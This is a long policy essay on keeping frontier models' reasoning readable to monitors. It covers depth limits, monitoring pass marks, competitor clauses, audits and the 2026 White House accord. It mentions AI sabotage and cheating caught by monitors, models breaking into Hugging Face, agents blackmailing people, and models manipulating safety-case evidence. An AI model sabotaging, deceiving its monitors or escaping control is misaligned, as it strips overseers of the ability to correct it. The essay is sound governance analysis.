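The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, has already recommended some qualified method rules. In January 2026, its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* proposed that developers should, "all else equal", prefer not to train the chain of thought to look nice. With the same qualification, it recommended preferring architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". It added that other considerations might override these recommendations, for example if future research shows that developers should supervise the reasoning process even if that makes it harder to monitor.

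The "until" clause is well drafted because it ties the preference to a purpose and describes when it should lapse. It would be better with a test of what counts as similar insight. "All else equal" is much weaker. A developer considers a new architecture because it expects the model to be cheaper or more capable, so all else is never equal when the choice arises. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models when the news about Astra came out. A company could adopt recurrent depth to cut its prices and truthfully say it had followed the brief.

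The brief does contain a firmer idea, that a developer might refuse a change that makes a model slightly more capable and its reasoning much harder to read. A number would turn this into a rule. For instance, a developer could promise to use readable architectures unless they required over 25 percent more compute, a handicap of about three months by the earlier arithmetic. At the savings researchers estimated for SMELT, this rule would still prohibit looping. If the savings grew past the limit, however, the developer could drop the readable architecture, so the rule would stop applying when dropping it saved the most compute. That is a serious weakness, but at least everyone would know the limit in advance.

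### Disclosure in place of a pass mark

The critic of Hubinger's rule suggested that companies could publish monitorability results for the models they use internally, without treating any score as a failure. A third party would approve the methods and see the unredacted results. With no pass mark, a developer has less reason to dispute each result. The published results can also include tests that are too experimental to use as pass-or-fail requirements, such as whether investigators can find a flaw that another team planted in a model.

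Redwood Research's more detailed proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Companies would regularly report the depth of these models and their evidence about monitorability, and outsiders would verify both. Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they intend to trade performance against monitorability. They would disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff they devote to risky architectures, so that others could object before a design is finished.

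Part of this is already possible, since OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests and published GPT-5.4's results on them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argued that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but saw no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions.

Disclosing architectures has one possible downside. After the Astra report, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI warned that publishing technical methods helps other developers acquire the same capabilities. A depth figure reveals much less than a design, but rivals could still infer from it that a technique is worth trying.

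A developer can publish a terrible result and carry on, so disclosure restrains it only if customers, governments or rivals respond. Disclosure also makes other rules easier to keep, as early discovery of breaches did in the repeated games. A company that sees its rival's verified depth every six months has less reason to abandon its own limit because of a rumour.

### Combining the rules

Schulz (2025) outlined a safety case that suggests how a method rule and a result rule could be combined. The developer first shows that its model has no dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning. It then shows that a monitor reading the reasoning would detect any dangerous ability that depends on written reasoning. A depth limit makes the first claim more plausible before training starts, and tests on the finished model check both claims.

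The critic of Hubinger's proposal also wanted a combination. If companies gave up the most worrying architectures, they would have fewer bitter arguments over test results, and interpretability researchers would have more time. The options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | Clarity | Cost of checking | Resistance to gaming | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unreadable reasoning | Poor | High, and only after training | Poor, since tidy text can pass | Fair |
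| Depth limit | Good once the counting method is fixed | Low, and possible before training | Fair | Poor |
| Pass mark for monitoring | Fair | High for every model | Poor if the developer runs the test | Good |
| Verified disclosure | Fair | Moderate | Fair | Good |
| "All else equal" | Poor | Nobody can tell what would count as a breach | Poor | Good |
| Depth limit and pass mark | Good for designs, fair for results | High | Better than either alone | Fair |

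A depth limit may be most useful for setting what a developer has to prove. Below the limit, a developer would train its model and then have to pass the monitoring test before using it. To go above the limit, it would first have to show with prototypes that the deeper design was no harder to monitor. Redwood Research's proposed policies allow this, since each company would name in advance the evidence that could clear a suspect architecture. A developer with a good new monitoring method could then use a deeper design without waiting for the whole industry to rewrite its rules, but a faster model alone would not be enough.

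This arrangement would cost more than either rule alone, and the expense would be hardest on small developers. The pass mark would also be the only protection against models that become harder to monitor without getting deeper. OpenAI attributes much of the recent decline to general ability, so a company that could afford only one rule should probably choose the pass mark and have someone outside the company run the test.

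## What should justify relaxing a constraint?

A developer that adopts a depth limit or a pass mark will probably ask to relax it one day. The request may be sensible, but it will come from the people who gain most if it is granted. Everyone else can judge it more easily if they have decided beforehand which reasons would justify granting it.

### A rival has already dropped the safeguard

Competitor clauses rest on this reason. OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used it to class Astra as Critical in September. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability and doesn't add comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

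- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

If OpenAI can't find out what a rival has done, it keeps its safeguards. Under another, looser passage in the framework, OpenAI's safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't cover that decision, so a rival's carelessness could influence it without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause.

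Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the burden of proof on tightening safeguards rather than relaxing them. Anthropic had already given up its fixed safeguards for future models, so it no longer needs a clause for lowering them. Instead, an appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic will hold itself to a higher standard because of what competitors are doing.

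| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors at or near this level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
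| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, and it may have none if it can't tell how careful its competitors are. Suppose three competitors are near the threshold and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each has strong safeguards. If its doubts about them are independent, it is only 73 percent sure that all three do (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), which may not count as strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards in place when it lacks information about its rivals.

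If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, its risk report must cover what the company knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement is good because a company that uses the industry's recklessness as a justification ought to be trying to reduce it.

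### Why a rival's lapse is a weak excuse

In the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit comparisons with competitors in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks then published. One that is easy to miss is in Meta's framework from February 2025, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models could each keep the other below the threshold.

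The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible, since a terrorist who can already get help from an unguarded model may gain little from a second one. But before relying on it, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would leave the total risk about the same.

Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are harder still to judge, because the rival may keep some secret and outsiders can't see everything it did in training.

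Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues point out that, for deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. But an attacker might choose the best-known model, or combine two models with different strengths.

The excuse is much worse for accidents. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident in some period, a more careful developer has a 1 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is

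1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95 percent.

If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the chance becomes

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 percent.

Lowering the safeguards adds 3.8 percentage points to the total risk of an accident. It would have added 4 points without the rival, so the rival's carelessness is almost no justification for lowering them. In general, if the rival's risk is *r* and the developer's own risk rises from *a* to *b*, the total risk rises by (1 − *r*)(*b* − *a*). The rival would need a 50 percent chance of an accident for its presence to halve the risk added by copying it.

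OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this. A developer with a 4.9 percent risk is more protective than one with a 5 percent risk, but their combined risk would still be 9.66 percent. The protection depends on OpenAI's other promise, not to increase the overall risk "meaningfully", and OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

The problem grows when several companies reason in the same way. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 1 percent risk, and one after another lowers its safeguards until its risk is 5 percent:

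| Developers that have lowered their safeguards | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 percent |
| One | 8.7 percent |
| Two | 12.4 percent |
| Three | 16.0 percent |
| Four | 19.4 percent |
| Five | 22.6 percent |

Each developer that relaxes a constraint adds slightly less risk than the one before, so the last to do so can most easily excuse it, even though the total risk has more than quadrupled by then. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also suggest that assuming the risks are independent may be too optimistic for loss of control, because several escaped models could interact and make one another more dangerous.

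By contrast, one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so good practice elsewhere raises the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A rival's safety lapse can justify relaxing some safeguards against misuse if attackers can easily get the same help from a model that anyone can download. But it is a poor reason to relax a rule that a model's reasoning must stay readable. That rule guards against sabotage by the developer's own model and loss of control over it, and a rival's dangerous model doesn't reduce those risks.

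### When another safeguard protects as well

A developer has a better case for relaxing a constraint if it can replace the old protection with one that works equally well. OpenAI's framework contains part of the necessary test. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach, and a report describes the remaining risk. A full safety case would show that the safeguards are sufficient together. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings complexities that make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

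A safety case for relaxing a constraint should compare all the protection before the change with all the protection after it. Suppose one monitor reads a model's reasoning and another inspects the network's internal activity. Each misses 10 percent of sabotage attempts, and their mistakes are independent, so together they miss 1 percent. If the developer stops protecting the reasoning and loses the first monitor as a result, it will miss ten times as many attempts, even though the remaining monitor is just as good as the one it lost.

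The result also depends on how the safeguards are connected. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 starts with detectors that check the network's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. As a hypothetical example, if the detectors flag 90 percent of sabotage attempts and the investigators recognise 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent. If the reasoning became less informative and the investigators recognised only 70 percent, the system would catch 63 percent, or 70 percent with perfect detectors. To do better, the developer would have to improve the investigators or find another way to catch what they miss.

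Models may also help produce the evidence in a safety case. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate AI research, it might do much of the work behind risk assessments, and analysts would have to consider that models might have manipulated the results. A developer that wants to give up readable reasoning should therefore avoid relying on evidence from a model that is already hard to monitor.

### When the constraint has stopped working

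Some constraints guard against a danger that turns out to be smaller than their writers feared. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level called for more testing instead, explaining that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it studied the threat. This was a good kind of reason because it concerned the danger itself, as the evidence about laboratory bacteria did when the NIH relaxed its rules.

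OpenAI made a different kind of change when it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and left the subject to its usage rules and other work. That may have been sensible, but no test of a model could show whether it was. A developer that narrows a rule's purpose should defend the new purpose openly, since it hasn't found that the old danger is gone.

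As readable reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring, the danger it guards against remains. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, access to the reasoning raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 60 to 95 percent. If access raised the share only from 60 to 75 percent in a later model, the gain would be less than half as large. But a developer that gave up readable reasoning would still lose 15 percentage points of detection and need to make up for them elsewhere.

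The cause of the decline matters too. A developer might adopt a design that makes reasoning less informative, then argue that it can drop the remaining rules because the reasoning is no longer informative. Accepting this argument would let a company weaken a constraint in small steps and use the resulting damage to justify relaxing it further. A fair test would compare the new model with one trained under the rule throughout.

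### Stronger models for defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train "much smarter models quickly" is defence against other AI. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers and may help someone engineer a pathogen. Pachocki also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives, and to trick or blackmail people into helping them. Defenders will need powerful models to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. But Pachocki warns that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

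The argument has some force, because a developer can't protect anyone from other people's models by declining to build its own. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. A constraint could use up part of that time. Suppose defenders would get a powerful model six months before attackers had anything similar, but a ban on looped layers delayed that model by two and a half months, the top of the range estimated earlier. Defenders would have three and a half months left. If they could repair the most important systems in three months, the delay would do little harm, but if they needed five, it would leave some of those systems exposed.

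Much of this work doesn't require a new model. Pachocki describes the window as a time to use "the best available models" to improve security. OpenAI's policy paper also blames insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which have troubled organisations for decades. A hospital that can't afford to install the software fixes it already has won't be much safer if a better model finds more flaws. So the defence argument supports giving existing models to defenders at least as strongly as it supports training new ones.

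A more capable model also adds to the danger. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their cybersecurity skills. A defensive model may need deep access to the systems it protects, which makes it particularly important that people can monitor it. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a forum response to the essay, accepts that cyber defence is the main argument left for scaling AI, but notes that the threat also comes from scaling. Each developer that builds a stronger model for defence gives the others another reason to do the same.

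Someone who fears a sudden attack could reply that a developer that waits for proof of the threat will finish its defences too late. A narrow exception, which could apply before any attack had happened, would address much of this worry. The developer would have to name the threat, show that models trained within the constraint can't do the defensive job, and give the new model only to people doing that job. A general need for defence would not justify releasing a product to everybody.

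### When keeping the rule would put a careless developer in front

A competitor clause concerns the harm a rival's model can already do, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause mainly because of concern about who would build the next models if careful developers stopped.

A made-up example shows when this could justify relaxing a rule. Suppose a careful developer has a 50 percent chance of staying ahead of a careless one if it keeps the rule, and a 70 percent chance if it relaxes it. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful developer leads while keeping the rule, and 20 percent if the careless one leads. Keeping the rule gives a total risk of

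(0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 20) = 12.5 percent.

Relaxing the rule reduces the total risk as long as the risk from the careful developer's own model stays below about 9.3 percent, nearly twice its level under the rule. But if relaxing the rule raised the developer's chance of leading only to 55 percent, that limit would fall to about 6.4 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for constraints that put a developer far behind, and weak for those that delay it by a few weeks.

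Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and a developer making its own estimates will be tempted to choose flattering ones. Every leading company can believe that it is the careful one. The example also leaves out the rival's response. If the rival relaxes a rule too, the careful developer's chance of leading may fall back to 50 percent, with both companies more dangerous than before.

Pachocki's essay describes this pressure at OpenAI. The company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI plays a growing part in developing its successors, because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet Pachocki doesn't think that greatly speeding up this research is right for the research community as a whole. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, and calls for widely mandated "safety bars" that auditors, governments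 or international bodies could enforce. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in the forum response, agreed that voluntary slowdowns are hard to rely on and wanted outsiders to be able to see whether companies meet shared standards.

Fear of a careless rival is therefore a better reason for a rule that binds every developer than for exempting one of them. A developer that still asks for an exemption should identify the rival, estimate how close it is, explain what safety work the extra lead would allow, and say what it has done to get the rival to accept the same limit.

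### Is cost alone ever enough?

A developer could argue for relaxing a rule because the change would make people safer or because it would benefit the developer. Companies rarely make the second argument in writing. Williams and colleagues found that no safety framework openly mentioned the fear of falling behind, although safeguards can be expensive and slow.

One way to separate safety reasons from commercial ones is to ask whether the developer would still want the exemption if it couldn't profit from it. A company that says it needs a deeper model to protect hospitals could agree not to sell that model to anyone else for a year. If it no longer wants the exemption on those terms, its reason was probably commercial.

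Cost matters to whether a constraint is a good one. Suppose a limit on architecture costs a developer $100 million and helps it catch one more sabotage attempt in every hundred. If spending the same money on monitoring would catch five more, the developer should be able to replace the limit with the monitoring. But the replacement is justified on grounds of risk only if the developer actually spends the $100 million on monitoring.

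Cost alone is a bad reason to relax a constraint, because the threat of an expensive delay is part of what makes the constraint work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by one of the people who developed responsible scaling policies with METR, gives their first goal as creating "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. If an expensive delay were enough to justify relaxing a constraint, a developer could escape it by preparing its safeguards late.

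Unforeseen costs are the hard case. If a developer expected a constraint to require 5 percent more compute and finds that it requires 50 percent more, that should be enough to start a review, which might find a cheaper way to get the same protection. The extra cost shouldn't decide the outcome unless the original rule set a maximum. A developer that isn't willing to accept unlimited costs should say so when it makes the promise, because a limit announced after costs have risen looks like an excuse even when it is reasonable.

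### How should a developer revise a rule?

A developer should write its criteria for relaxing a constraint early, before it knows which of its own models a new rule would stop. OpenAI, for example, expected in April 2025 to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might have reached that level. The changes it described that day mostly made the framework stricter, so there is no sign that it was loosening the rules to accommodate Astra.

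Whoever wants the exemption should bear the burden of proof, so that the constraint stays in place when the evidence is uncertain. Otherwise a developer could benefit from running too few tests. The criteria should also state how large a loss of protection is acceptable and how sure the developer must be that the loss is no larger.

Advance notice gives other people time to check the argument for relaxing a constraint. Anthropic has to publish changes to its policy no later than the day they take effect, so it could give no notice. It asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and a similar period would suit a proposal to relax a constraint. At the pace METR reports, the tasks a rival's models can complete would get about 21 percent longer in that time. But the developer could keep training under the old rule, so it would fall behind only by as much as that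 rule slows it in a month. Notice would also let rivals prepare a response, which would make an unjustified exemption less rewarding.

An emergency might call for a faster way to relax a constraint. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency only in consultation with government authorities. A developer could combine such consultation with a full review afterwards, and give up the exemption if the reviewers rejected it. As in the theory of escape clauses, someone other than the developer should be able to confirm that the emergency exists.

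Outside review is still immature. Anthropic calls its own version an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Its governance also has an odd gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy that gives it this power. An exemption procedure offers little protection if rewriting the procedure is easier for the company than getting an exemption.

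Every exemption should expire, and an amount of progress may be a better limit than a date. For example, an exemption could end when effective compute has grown fourfold, an interval Anthropic once used for its tests. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, the exemption would last about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year, it would last less than four months. The developer would therefore have to renew its evidence more often when capabilities are growing quickly, because old evidence becomes unreliable sooner. The exemption could also have a final end date, in case people disagree about how much progress has happened.

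A constraint should have a scheduled review but should not expire automatically. If renewing it required everyone's agreement, a developer that disliked it could end it by waiting for the expiry date and refusing to renew.

Having a way to restore a constraint matters most when the change is difficult to undo. OpenAI's competitor clause partly provides this, since a rival that improves its safeguards also raises the minimum for OpenAI. But OpenAI hasn't said when it would restore its earlier safeguards. A developer that has changed its architecture needs a working, readable design to return to, and keeping one ready takes compute. If a developer trained a fallback model with a tenth of the compute used for its main model, the earlier formula implies a delay of about 1.2 months.

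### A request for more recurrent depth

Suppose a developer has promised to keep the NLS depth of its models below 11,000 steps. Its best model runs 60 layers twice for each token, which comes to 10,680 steps. The developer wants its next model to run the layers four times, which would raise the depth to 21,360 steps. It expects this change to save 15 percent of the training compute and let it reach the same level of ability about 2.1 months sooner.

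The developer first cites a rival that is rumoured to use six passes. A rumour is not rigorous confirmation, and the rival's model wouldn't make sabotage by the developer's own model any less likely. The two-month delay is a fairly predictable disadvantage. If the developer is four months ahead, it can accept the delay. If it is level with the rival, it has a reason to propose a common limit and ask for evidence of how many passes the rival uses.

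It also argues that the deeper model would be better at finding security flaws. But it plans to sell the model to all its customers, and it hasn't tested whether the two-pass design could find the same flaws if given more time. It could submit a narrower request for a model that only security teams would use.

The developer's evidence about monitoring deserves more attention. The developer trained two prototypes that differ only in the number of passes and tested its whole monitoring system on both. The system caught 95 percent of planted sabotage by the two-pass model and 94 percent by the four-pass model. When the developer hid the written reasoning from the monitors, they caught only 80 percent of the two-pass model's sabotage, so the reasoning still contributes a good deal to detection.

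The developer measured a loss in protection of one percentage point, but it ran only 300 tests on each prototype. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the real loss could be more than four points. If the developer's criteria allow a loss of no more than two points, it hasn't yet shown that it meets them. It would need about 4,000 tests on each prototype to rule out a loss of more than two points, assuming the measured loss stayed at one. The tests would also have to be varied, because thousands of near copies of one task would reveal little about other tasks.

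For now, the developer should get permission to train a larger pair of prototypes but not the full model. If the result holds, the developer could get an exemption for one full model with at most four passes. Outside testers would repeat the comparison on the finished model before the company's staff could use it. The exemption would end once effective compute had grown fourfold, and any later model would have to meet the old limit unless the developer proved its case again.

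Looping might be easier to reverse than most architecture changes. If the developer trained its model to work well with either two passes or four, it could return to two when monitoring got worse, without repeating pretraining. But a model that has learned to reason with four passes may write down less of its reasoning, even when limited to two, than a model that never had more than two. The testers would have to check the model at both settings before the developer could rely on returning to two passes.

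## Who can hold a developer to a constraint?

A developer can write good criteria for relaxing a constraint and then ignore them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for real control. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping it still changes the outcome. That person must also answer for failing to do so.

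Enforcement depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered and how much the developer then loses. Suppose a developer could save $75 million, or 15 percent of the cost of a $500 million training run, by secretly breaking a limit on architecture. If outsiders have a one in four chance of discovering the breach, it is profitable on average unless discovery costs the developer at least $300 million. If the chance is one in 20, that threshold rises to $1.5 billion.

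### Reputation, staff and boards

The only penalty for breaking most of today's promises is a damaged reputation, and the public can't punish a breach it doesn't know about. Anthropic lost some supporters' trust when it openly withdrew its pledge to pause, but investors and suppliers don't seem to have minded. By September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Many of these agreements run for years, which would make a long pause even more expensive.

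Staff are more likely than outsiders to notice a breach. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Leaders of several rival companies then said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

A resignation can change public debate, but it may not stop a training run. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff may also miss the significance of what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider importance until an audit in July.

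Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish who can stop a system and when that arrangement took effect. The laboratory would also publish a figure that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. It could do this alone, without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' abilities. OpenAI could already provide some of this information, since its September halt exposed a delay of two and a half hours. Publication would make it harder for a company to claim after a breach that nobody had been responsible, though it wouldn't prevent the breach.

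Boards have the authority to enforce a constraint, which most staff lack. But directors learn about training mainly from the managers they supervise, and they may share the managers' view that a constraint has become too burdensome. Anthropic's board approved removing the pledge to pause. A director who tolerates an undisclosed breach risks little unless it leads to a visible disaster.

### Evaluators inside the company

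Amodei proposed a stronger check in a September essay, *We must pace the frontier*. He promised Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Access of this kind would help most with method rules, because an evaluator could read the software that calculates rewards. But the evaluator would have to look at nearly every training run. If a company does 200 runs and breaks the rule in four of them, an evaluator who inspects 20 at random has only a 35 percent chance of finding a breach. OpenAI's automatic scan for accidental grading can cover all the runs, so evaluators might do better to plant deliberate breaches and see whether the scan finds them.

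Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that today's independent evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop" the training when they find a breach. A company that dislikes a warning can ignore it, or end the evaluator's access and accept some bad publicity. They suggest that laboratories first publish their arrangements and later sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop them. Laws would eventually make those arrangements permanent.

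### How much can an audit establish?

An audit is more formal than a visit by evaluators, because the auditor checks a company's claims against a standard and publishes a conclusion that other people can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice and depends heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

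They recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at that level could probably find an honest mistake, such as a reward system accidentally given access to the model's reasoning, but might miss a training run that a company was determined to hide.

Training changes quickly enough to make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse when one of them stops being true. A finding about a limit on architecture, for example, could lapse whenever the company changes the number of layers or loops.

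The auditor's independence matters too, because companies usually pay the firms that audit them. The proposal includes standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. Insurers and government buyers could require audits, so a company that failed one might lose its insurance or contracts, which would be a more definite penalty than a bad reputation.

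Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of this is premature because companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for an auditor to confirm or refute (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

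Cotra wants outside investigators to start by producing evidence, which means forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying data as possible. Other companies could then try a promising safeguard on their own models, and independent scientists could judge the investigators' work. An auditor that publishes only a verdict is hard to assess, and a company could hire a lenient one without anyone noticing. Even METR, which is committed to openness, described its methods but left out its prompts and code in its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

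This objection is much stronger for some constraints than for others. An auditor can't confirm that a model is safe to train if researchers don't agree on how to tell. But the auditor can count a model's layers and loops or read the software that calculates its rewards, so audits of method rules could start now. Audits of a pass mark for monitoring would have to wait until researchers trusted the test. Companies might then favour rules that are easy to audit over rules that protect people better.

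### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

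1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, which many earlier promises did not, but it doesn't limit what a company may train or how. A company could adopt neuralese, monitor it badly and still comply, as long as its controls worked as the company designed them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add a limit later.

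At first the commitments had no dates. In early December the companies promised to hire an auditor and set up the internal team by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board review by then. They set no date for finishing an audit, so although outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, they may wait a long time to learn what the auditor found.

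Trump called the accord "morally binding", but breaking it carries no formal penalty. The officials who oversee it, known as the Super Intelligence Force, have no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). They have warned companies that they won't tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes, and they are building a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

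Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Such organisations in American finance can fine or expel their members. An AI version with the same powers would increase the penalties for breaching a constraint, but the companies it was supposed to punish might also write its rules.

In August 2026, companies agreed to a separate voluntary arrangement for the government to review leading models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or which thresholds apply. A company could break such an agreement without anyone outside the government being able to tell.

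### Agreeing on a pace

Amodei's essay went further than the accord. He hoped that the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

METR's figures illustrate the case for a shared limit. At the latest pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older pace. If only one company kept to the older pace, it would end the year with a model that can complete tasks about a third as long as its rival's can. If both companies slowed down, neither would lose ground.

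On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This resembles an if-then commitment that all the companies would make together. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

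One advantage of perplexity for this purpose is that it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark tasks. Wang and colleagues also linked lower perplexity to a greater ability to reason without writing, so a limit on perplexity might also slow the loss of readable reasoning. A ban on particular techniques can't do that if better pretraining is causing the loss.

But companies would first have to agree on exactly how to measure perplexity, which depends on how a model divides text into tokens. A perplexity of 8 on tokens that average four characters is equivalent to 0.75 bits of uncertainty per character. A model that predicts the same text equally well, but uses tokens that average five characters, has a perplexity of about 13.5 (2^(5 × 0.75)). Measuring uncertainty per character solves this problem, but the companies would still need a test text that no model had seen in training.

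Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That is a serious problem for readable reasoning, because a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, the stage of training where optimization pressure has most of its effect and where Astra gained more control over what it wrote.

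A combination of measures would be harder to game. For example, companies could set limits on both perplexity and the length of task a model can complete, and require stronger safeguards as soon as a model reached either limit. But more measures would also give companies more to argue about. Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's figures is still useful, because a shared limit has to start from numbers that rivals can compare.

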